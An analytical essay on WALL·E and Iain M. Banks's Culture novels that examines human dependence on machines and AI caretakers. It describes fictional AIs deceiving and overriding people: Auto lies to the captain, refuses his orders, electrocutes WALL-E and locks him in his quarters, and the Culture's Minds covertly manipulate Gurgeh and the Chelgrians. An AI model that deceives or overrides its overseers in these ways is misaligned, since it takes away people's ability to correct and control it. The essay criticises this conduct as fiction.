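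Stanton told the Christian magazine WORLD that he had asked himself what would happen if people had their food and health care provided and nothing to do but enjoy a perpetual holiday. He thought their relationships might all become indirect, which is roughly what Forster imagined for Vashti. Stanton's complaint is wider than Forster's because it includes consumerism. In Groucho Reviews' *Andrew Stanton* (2008), he said he began with a robot collecting rubbish and worked backwards to people who bought too much. He described buying things as one of the ways people distract themselves from living. When Response's *Hello WALL·E !* raised the charge that Disney, of all companies, was attacking consumerism, he called the film a cautionary tale about taking anything too far.

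By that account, the Axiom's passengers became helpless because their holiday did not end. A shorter holiday might have been harmless, as the first five years may have been.

### An order that outlived its reason

Buy n Large had a sensible plan for ending the voyage. Each year the ship would send probes to Earth to look for plant life. If a probe brought back a living plant, the captain would put it into the holo-detector, and the ship would fly home by itself.

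In 2110, the year the cruise should have ended, the chief executive recorded a second message, for the autopilots only. He said that the clean-up had failed, that rising toxicity had made life on Earth unsustainable, and that it would be easier for everyone to stay in space than to fix the problem. Before putting on a gas mask and running, he ordered the autopilots to take control of everything and not to return to Earth.

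The Axiom's autopilot, Auto, is a ship's wheel with a single camera eye, hanging from the ceiling of the bridge. For nearly seven centuries, its secret order did not conflict with the public plan that the captains followed, because the probes sent out each year found nothing. No captain had reason to suspect that the order existed. Then WALL-E, the last working robot of his kind on Earth, found a seedling inside a refrigerator and gave it to a probe named EVE.

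Before the captain can see the plant, Auto's assistant steals it and puts it in an escape pod set to explode. Auto tells the captain that the probe's memory is faulty. When the captain later gets hold of the plant and demands to know why they cannot go home, Auto says the reason is classified. The captain makes it a direct order, and Auto plays him the message. The captain points out that the message is almost seven hundred years old and that the plant in his hand proves it wrong, but Auto calls this irrelevant.

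Auto obeys the captain unless its secret order requires otherwise, and even reveals the order when he asks. To carry out that order, it electrocutes WALL-E, locks the captain in his quarters and tips the ship so steeply that passengers slide out of their chairs. It does this even though it has no grudge against the passengers and gains nothing by keeping them aboard.

The order may well have been right in 2110, but the chief executive dropped the original plan's condition that people stay away only while the Earth was toxic. With that condition, the order would have lapsed when the Earth recovered, and probes were already checking for that every year. He also set no date for reviewing the order, and he kept it secret, so the people with most reason to reconsider it did not know it existed. After his death nobody with the authority to withdraw the order knew about it, and the captain lacked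 that authority even though he had evidence that the Earth had recovered.

Diaspar's founders made much the same mistake. Sledge made a different one, because his Directive was harmful from the day he wrote it and new evidence would not have improved it.

Auto argues, in only one line, that people on the Axiom will survive. They have done so for seven hundred years, and one seedling is thin evidence for moving everybody to a planet that still has violent dust storms. A cautious captain might have sent more probes. Auto never proposes this, because its order rules out a return however many plants are found.

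The captain answers that he doesn't want to survive, he wants to live, which is the usual complaint about comfortable dependence on machines. He has spent only one evening reading about Earth, so he knows much more about the life he is tired of than the one he is choosing.

### The captain takes the wheel

The captain is reluctant at first. He is nervous when he learns from the company's cheerful recorded message that a probe has found a plant and the ship can go home, and privately relieved when the plant turns out to be missing. He has never handled a book. He mistakes the word "manual" on the cover for a name and asks Manuel for instructions, until Auto opens the book for him.

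The captain's recovery starts with some dirt WALL-E leaves on his palm when they shake hands. He has it analysed by the computer, which identifies it as soil, dirt or earth. He asks the computer to define Earth, then the sea, and by night he has reached farms and hoedowns. He tells Auto excitedly that people used to put seeds in the ground and grow food, "like, pizza". Auto switches off the screen and says good night. The captain waits until Auto has gone, then whispers to the computer to define dancing.

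EVE brings the captain the plant. He plays back her recordings, expecting blue sky and grass, and sees mountains of rubbish. He nearly gives up. But the plant has started to wilt, so he waters it, remarking that it just needed someone to look after it. He looks up at his model of the Earth and decides they have to go back.

Auto has done everything for the captain until now, when it refuses an order from him. Locked in his quarters, the captain rewires a console to broadcast to the ship, then lures Auto downstairs by standing in front of a projected picture of the plant and pretending to hold it. He grabs the wheel and hangs on. Finally he gets to his feet, in front of passengers who have probably never seen anyone stand, and reaches the switch that turns the autopilot off.

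The rewiring is hard to believe, but the earlier steps are more convincing, and they depend on things the ship's designers happened to leave in place. The computer still holds accurate records of Earth and answers any question the captain thinks to ask, whereas Mond keeps the old books in a safe. The captain has kept his title, so at least some of the ship's machinery still obeys him. Auto, unlike the humanoids' Central, has an off switch a person can reach by hand.

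Two passengers recover by accident. WALL-E breaks the headrest of a woman named Mary while trying to squeeze past her, and her screen goes dead. She looks around and discovers that the ship has a pool. Later she switches off John's screen so that he can see the stars, and the two end up splashing each other and ignoring the robot lifeguard. Unlike the slow faults in Forster's Machine, the failure of Mary's screen is sudden and complete, and it leaves her with something better to look at. If the screen had only flickered for a year, she might have learned to put up with it.

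### Could they manage on Earth?

According to the company's message, low gravity may have caused "some slight bone loss", which a few laps of the jogging track will fix. The captain looks down at his legs and asks whether the ship has one.

Rochfort (2014), writing for a student science blog, doubts that the passengers could have walked unaided on the ship, let alone under the Earth's gravity. Real astronauts do weaken quickly. Crews on the Russian space station Mir lost an average of one to two per cent of their bone mass a month, according to the blog post *WALL-E* (2008). Discover's *WALL-E's Right* notes that astronauts weaken because of weightlessness more than luxury, and that they exercise hard to limit the damage.

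The Axiom has gravity, since John falls to the floor when he leaves his chair and the water stays in the pool. The passengers' weakness must therefore come mainly from lying down all their lives, though that would still leave an adult who had never stood in serious trouble. Although the portraits of past captains show each one softer than the last, seven hundred years is fewer than thirty generations, far too short for the slow selection that produced Wells's Eloi, and nobody on the Axiom has tampered with embryos as Huxley's technicians do. If upbringing made the passengers weak, their children could still grow up strong. The toddlers in the ship's nursery, who spend their days motionless in hover rings, could probably learn to walk as soon as somebody lifted them out.

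Farming would be harder, since the passengers have never done it and their captain thinks pizza is a crop. The computer can tell them when to sow, but without practice their first harvests would surely be poor. Unlike the survivors of the collapse in Forster's story, however, they still have the Axiom's food supply and robots after it lands, so a failed harvest need not kill anyone.

After one early screening, Stanton felt that half the audience expected the humans to die out soon after the film ended. Jim Capobianco, another Pixar director, then made a closing-credits sequence that continues the story. People and robots farm and build together, and the seedling grows into a tree. The style of the pictures moves through the history of art, starting with cave painting.

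The credits show that the settlers succeed, but they show little of how. They skip the first winter, and no one in them is shown wanting to go back to the chairs. They are more useful for showing what recovery might consist of. The settlers keep their robots and work beside them, and probably still could not build one, so some of their dependence remains. But they have work to do, they know what happened to the Earth, and no autopilot is hiding orders from them. The society in Huxley's *Island* reaches a similar state by doing without most machinery.

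The film doesn't address whether the passengers consent to returning to Earth. When the captain activates the holo-detector, the hoverchairs carry sleeping passengers out of their cabins to the main deck. They cheer like spectators when he stands up, but nobody asks them whether they want to go, and some of them must have liked the cruise. The captain has better evidence for leaving than the chief executive had for making everyone stay, but he doesn't give the passengers a vote either. He could have landed the ship and let anyone who preferred it remain aboard.

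### The passengers' bodies

In an early version, the passengers were green, boneless, see-through creatures like jelly, who spoke gibberish and had a royal family. WALL-E led the robots in a revolt against them, and the audience would learn only at the end that the creatures were descended from people. Stanton found this too bizarre. In Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on ‘Wall-E’* (2008), an interview supplied by Disney, he recalled that the invented language became a burden on the audience. About a year and a half into the work, he turned the passengers into "big babies", who could grow from infants into toddlers as humanity started again.

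Andrew Stanton, the film's director, took the idea of the humans' softness from a NASA adviser who told him about disuse atrophy, the wasting of unused muscle and bone. "I actually tried to avoid obesity," he said in an interview quoted on a biology blog. He wanted the humans to look like blobs and babies, and he saw their having to stand on their own feet as a metaphor for growing up.

Many critics still saw the film's humans as fat people. Daniel Engber, in Slate's *Fat-E*, accused the film of treating a fat body as the sign of a greedy culture that makes people gain weight and harms the planet. He argued that the comparison works only for viewers who already believe that fat people are lazy, weak-willed and stupid. He countered that genes account for up to eighty per cent of the variation in body weight, and that obesity is most common among the poorest Americans, who consume less than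 thin, rich ones. He imagined a fat viewer walking out of the cinema while the rest of the audience stared at her.

Grist's *The new film Wall-E gets it right* answered that the eighty per cent figure applies to differences among people living in the same environment, so it cannot explain why obesity rates rose so sharply within a few decades. It added that modern farming, environmental damage and obesity are closely connected.

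Grist is right about the statistic, and the Axiom illustrates it. Everyone aboard has the same chair and drinks the same meals, so genes could account for most of the differences in weight between passengers, even though the chairs and meals made all of them heavier. But this does little to answer Engber's main charge against the film. If an environment makes people fat, their bodies are poor evidence of their characters, and it is unfair to laugh at them. Stanton's portrayal of the passengers as babies doesn't answer the charge either, since Engber had complained that this kind of satire treats fat people as infants.

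The film's portrayal of its passengers is kinder than Engber allows. John and Mary let go of their chairs to catch the falling toddlers, and the captain acts bravely without losing any weight. Even so, the passengers' shape biases the viewer against them, much as Vashti's fungus-white face biases Forster's reader against her. The scene of two men talking by screen while they float side by side would be just as sad if both were athletes, but the scene of John on his back, waving his arms, relies on his body for its laugh.

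## How the Culture's Minds run a society and what people do in it

The Minds that fly the Culture's starships don't need their passengers, just as Auto doesn't need the captain in *WALL-E*, and no passenger could take control of the ship from a Mind. Yet people in the Culture climb mountains, bring up children, call votes and leave when they like. Banks described the institutions that allow this in his essay "A Few Notes on the Culture", and the awkward cases appear in his novels and stories. His friend Ken MacLeod, another science fiction writer, posted the essay to an internet newsgroup for him in August 1994. *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks’s Culture Novels* (2017) points out that the essay gives Banks's own ideas fairly directly because it did not need an interesting plot.

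### Independence in space

The Culture began as an alliance of ships and space habitats that needed one another's support to win and keep their independence from the nation-states and companies they had grown out of. Banks thought that living in space made this outcome likely. A government can besiege a rebel district on a planet, but a siege does little to a habitat, which has to be nearly self-sufficient anyway. If the government destroyed the habitat, it would lose everything the habitat might have produced, and Banks reckoned that killing a hundred rebels usually creates two or three hundred more.

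Banks admitted that this was the point where his history could most easily have gone the other way, and he assumed that governments had won such struggles before. But he expected the chance to come again, and wrote that repression has to win every time while its opponents "need only triumph once". This understates the rebels' task, because a free alliance can fall to a new tyranny and so has to keep winning too, unless something makes freedom more stable than repression.

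People who live surrounded by vacuum know that they will die if their neighbours or their machinery fail. Banks expected generations of this dependence to produce close co-operation inside each habitat and loose relations between habitats, or "socialism within, anarchy without". This view of dependence is unusual in this kind of fiction. Forster's people rely on their machinery just as heavily, but it keeps them apart.

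Vacuum also gives great power to whoever controls the air. Banks considered a distant government trying to hold on to a habitat, but he said little about a tyrant already inside one. In the novels, a Mind holds that power from inside nearly every large ship and habitat, so the inhabitants' freedom depends more on what the Minds are like than on the nature of space.

### Abundance and optional work

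Most of the Culture's thirty trillion people live on Orbitals, ring-shaped artificial worlds about three million kilometres across. An Orbital circles a star and spins about once a day, which gives its inhabitants gravity and nightfall. Banks conceded that no real material might be strong enough to build one. Orbitals are attractive because they need so little matter. The matter in one Earth would make 1,500 of them, each with twenty times the Earth's surface and room for perhaps fifty billion people, or seventy-five trillion in all, more than twice the Culture's population. The loose rock in an ordinary solar system is usually enough for at least one. With land so plentiful and automatic factories producing everything else, nobody needs money.

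Banks was a socialist, and he used the essay to defend economic planning. He compared the market to evolution, because both try everything and keep what works, but he objected that nothing in a market distinguishes people suffering from matter going unused. He favoured planning because it can aim at a goal, but only if ordinary citizens constantly help to choose the goals and design the plans, which he said no real planned economy had ever allowed. The Culture is a poor test of this argument, since almost any way of sharing things out would look good where nothing is scarce.

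Computers without consciousness run the factories, so nobody is exploiting a thinking machine. Banks compared such a computer to an insect that pollinates a tree whose fruit a human later eats. Some processes need an intelligent supervisor, and people or machines take this on because they find it interesting. The Culture can adjust the amount of supervision to match the number who want to do it.

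Mustapha Mond also keeps people in jobs that machines could do and says it is for their own good. But Mond breeds people for those jobs and gives them no choice, while nobody in the Culture has to work. It might still be hard to take much pride in a job that exists only because somebody wanted one.

### What a Mind does all day

The Minds do the behind-the-scenes work of governing, according to Brett's (2023) *Review of The Culture of "The Culture"*. An Orbital's Mind usually lives in the Hub, a station at the centre of the ring. It runs the transport, factories and repairs, directs passing ships, connects everyone's calls and answers questions. The largest ships, the General Systems Vehicles, carry millions of people. According to Banks, each of these ships knows everything the Culture knows and can do anything the Culture can do.

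This largely answers the complaint about breakdown. "The Machine Stops" had one Mending Apparatus, which nobody could repair. If the Culture lost a thousand ships and Orbitals, it would lose a great many people but very little knowledge, and any surviving General Systems Vehicle could presumably rebuild the society. Spare copies protect against accidents and wars, but they wouldn't help if the Minds in general stopped caring about people.

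People stay in touch with the Hub through a terminal, a small device that may look like a pen. Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks*, quotes a passage from *The Player of Games* (1988) about people who fell off cliffs and survived because their terminals relayed the scream and the Hub sent a drone to catch them in mid-air. Frightening stories in the Culture tend to begin with somebody losing a terminal or leaving it behind. Leach compares the relationship to that of parent and child. The comparison fits the rescues, but adults in the Culture, unlike children, don't need permission to go out alone and can leave the terminal at home.

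None of this seems to take up much of a Mind's attention. The Hub in *Look to Windward* (2000) says that it has billions of separate thoughts a second, while a person has twenty or thirty. Minds in *Excession* (1996) spend their spare time inventing universes with different physical laws and playing in them, which they call Infinite Fun (Fetlińska, 2018, *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series*).

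### Votes and manners

Anyone, human or machine, may vote on a question if they can reasonably claim that the result would affect them. A Hub or a similar machine then usually carries out the decision. Humans take turns as liaison officers but have little power, because the Culture holds fairly strictly to the rule that the more someone wants power, the less they should get. Ships are less democratic, since a ship is in effect its Mind's body. Banks wrote that even the most arrogant ship will pretend to listen when its guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova, or more parkland on board.

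This kind of voting works well for a question like the parkland, where people understand the choice and can see the result. On larger questions, voters rely on Minds for much of what they know, as well as to carry out the decision. People tell the Minds what they want by voting, and the Minds nearly always respect the vote, but if every Mind refused, the voters could do nothing about it.

The Culture has no laws, only manners. People may stop inviting someone who behaves badly to parties, refuse to speak to him, or publish sarcastic anonymous articles about him on the network. Theft is rare because people can replace anything that doesn't have sentimental value. If a parent mistreats a child, which includes denying it an education, people close to the family can hold a small vote and supervise the child's upbringing with a Mind's help.

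The Culture offers a murderer treatment and a slap-drone, a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he doesn't kill again. Milder versions exist for people who are violent but haven't killed. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" also watch people closely and step in before they can do harm, but they do it to everyone, even over bath taps and pocketknives, while a murderer's slap-drone only stops him from killing again.

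Manners have a disadvantage compared with laws, because someone shunned for bad manners can't defend himself by showing that he broke no rule, and he has no court to appeal to. He can still look for other company, since an Orbital may hold billions of other people.

One of the Culture's strictest rules of manners protects people from the Minds by forbidding them to read anyone's mind. Fetlińska quotes a passage from *Excession* that describes thought and memory as practically the only private property the Culture recognises, and even thinking about reading another person's mind as rude. The rule matters because reading a mind would be easy when nearly everyone has a neural lace, an implant that grows into the brain, improves the memory and can record a personality.

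A ship named *Grey Area* breaks the rule by looking into the minds of people guilty of genocide on less advanced worlds, and it punishes them for what it finds. The other ships despise it anyway and call it by an obscene nickname, but they leave it free. The taboo therefore works only on Minds that care what other Minds think of them, which seems to be almost all of them.

The taboo also makes it easier to believe people in the Culture who say they are happy. Underhill says he is happy at the end of "With Folded Hands", but only because he has seen what the humanoids do to people who complain.

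### Bodies, danger and death

Genetic engineers gave the Culture's people many physical advantages. They can switch off pain and recover completely from wounds that would cripple or kill anyone now alive. They mature at a normal pace to the equivalent of our mid-twenties, stay there for about three hundred years, and then age and die. Their drug glands can produce up to three hundred compounds. Gurgeh, the champion games player in *The Player of Games*, likes one named Sharp Blue, which gives him no direct pleasure but makes complicated things look simple. Leach notes that most people instead use their glands to enjoy themselves.

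People in the Culture can also change sex, which takes about a year and requires only a kind of trance or a steady wish. By custom each person gives birth to one child. Banks argued that the ability to change sex also benefits society, because if the Culture treated women worse than men, more and more people would become men and the imbalance would show that something was wrong. Similarly, he argued that if people were free to spend most of their time intoxicated and did so, it would be a sign that their society's reality needed improving.

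This is a better warning system than the one in "The Machine Stops", where people got used to each fault and stopped complaining. People in the Culture reveal their discontent by what they do, so nobody has to complain to a committee. The system is imperfect, because fashion might change the proportion of men to women when nobody was treating either badly, and people who could cheer themselves up at will might put up with a good deal before anyone noticed. Somebody also has to act on the signal, a step Banks qualified with the words "one would hope".

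Most people in the Culture choose to die. They think death gives life its shape and consider it bad manners to pretend otherwise. After the usual funeral, a drone moves the body into the center of the local sun. People can instead become immortal, join a group mind, have an AI take over their personality, or go into Storage, a suspended sleep, with instructions to wake them in a century or when something interesting happens. In Clarke's Diaspar, by contrast, the founders decided these matters for everyone a billion years ago.

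People in the Culture can keep a copy of their minds, so an accident need not kill them permanently, though some do without one. On Masaq', the Orbital in *Look to Windward*, people raft on lava, and climbers risk permanent death. In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Caroline wants that risk back but cannot have it.

People study all their lives and also travel. Up to a tenth of the population may be between the stars at any time, although they could experience the same places artificially at home. Daily life is otherwise rather settled. Most people live in large households with plenty of aunts and uncles, and a family may pass an aircraft down through several generations. Banks thought some readers would find this peaceful and others rather disappointing. Anyone who objected to Diaspar's unchanging streets might object to the Culture for some of the same reasons, though nobody in the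 Culture is afraid to go elsewhere.

### Leaving

In "The State of the Art" (1989), a Culture ship, the *Arbitrary*, visits Earth in 1977. Linter, one of the people aboard, decides to leave the Culture and stay, and he gives up his drug glands. He argues that people on Earth are more natural than his own because they live as they must, while people in the Culture live as they want to. His colleague Diziet Sma replies that an amoeba is no more natural than a human being just because it is cruder.

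The ship thinks Linter is making a mistake, but it does what he asks because, as it explains in a passage Leach quotes, it could not reasonably decide he was mad. Linter dies in a street robbery in New York not long afterwards. Neither Mond nor the humanoids would have let anyone make a choice like his. But Linter still needed the ship's permission, which depended on its view of his sanity, and a less scrupulous ship could have found him mad.

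The Peace faction left the Culture rather than fight the Idirans, a species waging a religious war across the galaxy. It still includes millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals, and many of its people have said they will stay out until the majority gives up the future use of force. Their departure shows that the Culture lets people leave. It is weaker evidence that they can do without Minds, since those ships and Orbitals presumably took their Minds with them. Someone who wants to live without a Mind has to do roughly what Linter did.

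### Contact, for people who want to be useful

Contact sometimes pushes a society in a better direction at a turning point in its history, and sometimes leaves a planet alone to see what happens, as the *Arbitrary* does with Earth. Banks wrote that the Culture does not encourage immigration, because taking the best people from a poorer civilisation would look too much like colonialism.

Gurgeh shows what Contact can do for a bored person. He has beaten nearly everyone worth playing, and life at home has begun to seem pointless. Special Circumstances, partly by deceiving him, gets him to go to the Empire of Azad, a cruel state that chooses its emperor through a very complicated game. Gurgeh plays it against people who have studied it all their lives, and for the first time something important depends on how well he plays.

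Fal 'Ngeestra, in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), is one of a few dozen people, among trillions, whose guesses are good enough to interest a Mind. Norman's *The Culture of 'The Culture'* describes her as a Referrer, someone whose insight the Culture draws on for problems that seem insoluble. She first appears in the novel recovering from a leg broken in a climbing accident.

Very few people can do what Gurgeh or Fal 'Ngeestra does. Contact is a small part of the Culture, and most citizens rarely meet one of its ships. They can take only second-hand comfort in its work, as someone might take pride in their country's foreign aid without ever having left home. That comfort is worth something, but it is an odd remedy for feeling useless, because the people at home are no more needed than before. It also depends on there always being worse-off civilisations to help.

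### Why the Minds bother with people

Banks thought that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with the people who made them, and he gave several reasons why the Culture's Minds do not.

The Minds care about people partly because of how people built the first ones. Fetlińska quotes a passage from *Look to Windward* on this. A species would be foolish to build a mind greater than its own that loathed it, so each of the Culture's AIs keeps something of the character of the species behind it. Other civilisations have tried to make "perfect" AIs without any such inheritance, but these almost immediately Sublimed, leaving the material universe for good. Banks could as easily have imagined a mind with no human values that stayed and took what it wanted.

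He also thought that the Minds would find people interesting. He considered it a boring ambition for a machine to turn the whole universe into copies of itself. In *Excession*, a ship explains that it had a duty to get to know the people aboard and became fascinated by them. It had favourites, wrote to them after they left, and gossiped with other ships about whose careers had flourished and whose love affairs had lasted.

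Interest alone doesn't protect people much, since a collector may be fascinated by butterflies and still pin them to a board. The argument about boredom is also weaker than it looks, because a machine that enjoyed making copies of itself would not find it boring. Banks sometimes wrote as if any intelligent being would love variety, but he also said that the Culture's AIs want to experience and understand things because their designers made them that way. If so, people are safe as long as the designers keep making AIs that way, and for nearly all of the Culture's history the designers have been other AIs. These designers leave part of each new machine's personality to chance so that it will be an individual. A few machines turn out badly and have to accept redesign, a smaller role or exile.

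Masaq' Hub has a more personal reason for looking after people. During the Idiran War it was the Mind of a warship and destroyed Orbitals that still had people on them. It watched them die in what for a Mind was very slow motion. Eight hundred years later it tells the composer Ziller that killing is disgusting, and easy for something like itself. It says it means to spend the rest of its existence protecting its "quaint circle of fragile little bodies", and that it would give its life for them.

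That speech is moving and faintly insulting, rather like Banks's remark about passengers, pets and parasites. The remark covered drones as well as humans, and a drone is an AI about as clever as a human. So in practice the Culture is divided between the Minds and everyone else, human or drone. Officially there is no such division, because every sentient being is a person and has a vote. "Passenger" is probably the fairest of the three words, because humans and drones, unlike pets, can vote and leave.

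### Ziller's question

Ziller belongs to a species called the Chelgrians, and he has left his own world to live on Masaq'. He is writing a symphony for the night when the light of a star destroyed in the Idiran War reaches the Orbital. Norman suggests that art inside the Culture has become part of everyday life, while many of the individual artworks in the novels come from its margins, and Ziller fits this pattern.

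He asks the Hub whether it could write music as good as his. In effect it can, and he wants to know what is then the point of his writing a symphony, or of anybody doing anything. The Hub, speaking through a silver-skinned human body, replies at some length in a passage that readers have copied out on Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes*. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. A composer gets a feeling of achievement from writing a piece, whoever else could have written it.
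2. Listeners care who wrote it, and like to know that it was one of their own species.
3. People who spend days climbing a mountain could have flown to the top, so they must want the struggle more than the view.
4. Composing is like climbing.
5. It therefore doesn't matter that a Mind could produce an equally good symphony.

Ziller tries to block the first two steps by asking the Hub to ignore the composer's feelings and to suppose that the listeners don't know, or don't care, who wrote the music. The Hub answers that if they don't know, someone is hiding it from them and the comparison is unfair, and that if they don't care, they are unlike any group of humans it has ever met.

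The Hub then describes climbers who drag themselves to a summit, some of them risking permanent death, and find people picnicking there who came by aircraft. Ziller says he would be pretty annoyed. The Hub agrees that it is rather rude to land while people are still climbing, and says the picnickers ought to share their food and express their awe.

This is a good answer to anyone who gives something up because a machine does it better. Gay, the girl in "With Folded Hands", might have kept her violin if someone had given it to her. It also answers the Savage in *Brave New World*, who complained that people didn't have to suffer enough for anything. In the Culture, people can choose to go through days of pain for something they want, without anyone else having to catch typhoid.

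The Hub's argument works less well for Ziller. A climber does not usually climb for other people, but a composer writes partly to give listeners something they could not have had without him. The Hub can offer him only the second step of its argument, that listeners will value the symphony more if they know it is his. That seems true of music. People pay far more for a painting than for a perfect copy, and they still watch chess between humans who would lose to a computer. But a composer who depends on this is relying on his listeners' sentiment as well as the quality of his work, and a later generation might not share that sentiment.

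The argument fails for work that people value mainly for its result. A patient with a fatal disease wants the cure and doesn't much care who discovers it. If a doctor spent thirty years looking for a cure that a Mind could have supplied in an afternoon, she could not defend herself by saying that she enjoyed the search. The Culture doesn't need doctors of that kind, or engineers, and it already understands the physical laws of the universe well. The Hub has shown that people can still do things worth doing, but not that anybody needs them to, which Ziller had also asked about.

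Ziller goes on composing all the same. The Hub could have written something for the occasion itself, but it leaves the symphony to him. He finishes it and conducts the first performance.

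## Objections to the Culture and the replies

The Culture was Banks's "personal utopia", in a phrase Norman quotes, but Banks put many of the best arguments against it into his own novels. Later critics have mostly developed complaints that one of his characters had already made. Some object that humans in the Culture have nothing important to do. Others object that the Minds secretly manipulate them, that everyone depends on the Minds' goodwill, or that the Culture harms outsiders. A good reply to one of these complaints may not answer the others.

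### Horza's choice of sides

Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas*, is a shapeshifter from a nearly extinct species. He fights for the Idirans in their religious war against the Culture. When Perosteck Balveda, a Culture agent, asks him why, he replies that machines rule her people and that the Culture is "an evolutionary dead end". He says he doesn't care how many people the Idirans kill, because they are "on the side of life".

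The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath argues in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) that Horza really wants a culture that can give life a deeper meaning, so the machines may not be his main grievance. The Idirans take everything seriously, while the Culture gives its warships joke names such as *What Are the Civilian Applications?* Horza is also tired of hearing men from poorer planets talk with awe about the Culture's drug glands.

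On either reading, Horza objects to people's status under the Minds rather than to how well the Minds look after them. His complaint proves less than he wants. The Idirans have a strong sense of purpose, but that purpose is largely conquest, and the war caused 851.4 billion casualties. People can take their lives seriously and still be wrong about what to do with them. The Idirans don't repay Horza's loyalty either, and an Idiran soldier fatally injures him. He is more convincing as evidence that comfort and tolerance don't appeal to some people, which a defender of the Culture could admit.

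### Gurgeh and the two drones

In *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh apparently never discovers how Special Circumstances tricked him into going to the Empire of Azad. Mawhrin-Skel, a bad-tempered drone that Special Circumstances has supposedly thrown out, offers to help him cheat in a game against a brilliant girl. He wants a perfect win, so he accepts. The drone records him and threatens to publish the recording unless he gets it reinstated. He has to bargain with Special Circumstances for that, so he agrees to go to Azad. A fussy drone named Flere-Imsaho travels with him as a guide. In the novel's last lines, Banks reveals that the two drones are the same machine.

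Alan Jacobs, in The New Atlantis, treats the cheating as a sign that the Culture has not abolished scarcity, since not everyone can win. Gurgeh remarks that people on a backwater planet make one of his games important by betting on it, and he asks what anyone in the Culture could bet. The drone realizes that Gurgeh can still lose his reputation.

Banks wrote that the Culture exploits nobody, but Gurgeh, in *The Player of Games*, looks like an exception. The taboo against reading minds did not protect him from being manipulated, because Special Circumstances knew his behaviour well enough to guess what he would do. Any citizen whom the Minds had steered skilfully would believe that the idea was her own, so people in the Culture feeling free is rather weak evidence that they are.

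In the Minds' defence, Gurgeh comes home having done something that mattered, and a cruel empire has collapsed. He might well have refused if Special Circumstances had told him everything and asked. But the same defence would excuse almost any deception by a well-meaning caretaker, including the humanoids' story about Sledge's tumour.

### The Chelgrian war

Gurgeh's mission succeeds, but the Culture's plan for the Chelgrians, the composer Ziller's people, ends in a massacre. Abigail Nussbaum recounts the history in her review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013). For thousands of years, the Chelgrians had a caste system that treated the lowest castes as barely human. The Culture secretly manipulated their politics until a low-caste candidate won high office and began reforms. The lower castes then gained control of the military and took revenge on the higher ones, and the war stopped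 only after the Culture admitted what it had done. Publishers Weekly's *Look to Windward* puts the death toll at five billion, while Johnson, who hosts a science fiction podcast, puts it at four and a half billion in about fifty days.

Some Chelgrians have left the material universe and maintain a heaven for the rest. They refuse to admit the war dead until an equal number of Culture citizens have died. Quilan, a soldier whose wife died in the war, therefore comes to Masaq' to destroy its Hub, which would kill about a tenth of the Orbital's fifty billion people. His superiors have made him temporarily forget the mission in case a Mind reads his thoughts.

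The Hub finds out anyway. It has already decided to end its own life, out of guilt over the Idiran War and grief for a twin Mind that died in it. It had told Ziller that it would spend the rest of its existence protecting its people, but not how short that time would be. It makes sure that nobody on the Orbital will be harmed, and it and Quilan die together.

Strange Horizons concludes that good intentions and the Minds' enormous intelligence cannot guarantee good results. Nussbaum thinks the Chelgrian war is a weak test of whether the Culture should interfere, because anyone can condemn an intervention that kills billions, and such disasters are extremely rare in the novels. It is harder to say whether the Culture may remake another society when everything goes to plan. She also doubts that the Chelgrians would ever have reformed by themselves, since their own heaven enforces the castes.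 She points to a scene in which one of Quilan's superiors torments and murders a low-caste servant.

A defender could argue that the lives Contact has saved elsewhere justify the policy even though it sometimes fails. That may be true, but within the Culture anyone can vote on a decision that would affect them. The Chelgrians had no vote on this plan and did not know it existed, though they bore nearly all the risk.

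Huyler, a dead general whose recorded mind travels inside Quilan's head, notices that even after the war nobody in the Culture suggests closing Contact down. Nussbaum thinks the citizens want interference for much the same reason they want to raft on lava, because it makes their lives more interesting. They are sad for a while when it goes wrong, but the Minds that carried it out have to remember it.

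### Is Special Circumstances the price of utopia?

Jacobs, in The New Atlantis, calls Special Circumstances Banks's version of the locked closet in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", where a city's perfect happiness depends on the suffering of one child kept inside. He quotes an exchange from *Use of Weapons* (1990) in which Diziet Sma tells a recruit named Zakalwe that ordinary rules of right and wrong break down in the situations Special Circumstances handles. When Zakalwe says that some people might take this for an excuse for bad behaviour, Sma admits that it may be one, but says that at least her side needs an excuse. Jacobs reads this as an attempt to soothe a liberal conscience. He also likens the Culture's foreign policy to that of George W. Bush, whom Banks despised, because both would use force to spread their own idea of freedom.

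The comparison with Omelas fails because the Culture's comfort doesn't depend on anyone's suffering. The people of Omelas would lose their happiness if anyone comforted the child, but the Culture's comfort comes from its machines and energy supply, and nobody there would go hungry if Special Circumstances closed. Special Circumstances agents also mean to reduce suffering, even if they sometimes cause it. People who can't accept what the Culture does may leave and still live well, as the Peace faction did.

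Jacobs goes further and argues that people need struggle, so a society without struggles of its own will always have to find some outside. Part of his evidence is the premiere of Ziller's symphony. Anyone on Masaq' could experience it through a perfect simulation, but people badly want to be there in person and the stadium's seats are limited. They trade favours for tickets, which amounts to reinventing money, and they invite people they can't stand to dinner or even agree to go camping with them. Jacobs is right that longing survives in a world of plenty, but the example counts against his conclusion because these people have found something to strive for without an enemy or a victim.

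Banks gave Ziller a similar suspicion about people who never suffer. In Worlds Without End's excerpt from *Look to Windward*, Ziller tells the guests at a party that they scarcely seem capable of suffering, and so perhaps do not really live. A woman answers that this argument is ancient and that statistics have discredited it. She thinks suffering "demeans more than it ennobles", though she allows that it can be good in exceptional cases. Ziller complains that she is playing with words. He is partly right, but someone who thinks that suffering generally improves people should be able to show that it does.

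### A culture that exists to spread

Heath argues that the Culture wins because it spreads easily, and that this doesn't make it good. In the past, he says, a culture spread mainly when it supported strong institutions. Schoolboys were still memorising Cicero a thousand years after Rome fell because Rome had sustained a large and lasting empire. Today nearly every successful society has a market economy and a bureaucratic state, so no culture has much of an institutional advantage, and cultures compete on their ability to win people over. Heath borrows the idea of the meme from the biologist Richard Dawkins, one of whose examples is the chain letter, which spreads because it persuades enough people to pass it on, even if it does them no good.

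On this reading, Banks imagined the trend continuing until machines had solved every practical problem. The winner would then be whichever culture most appealed to people's tastes and was keenest to make converts.

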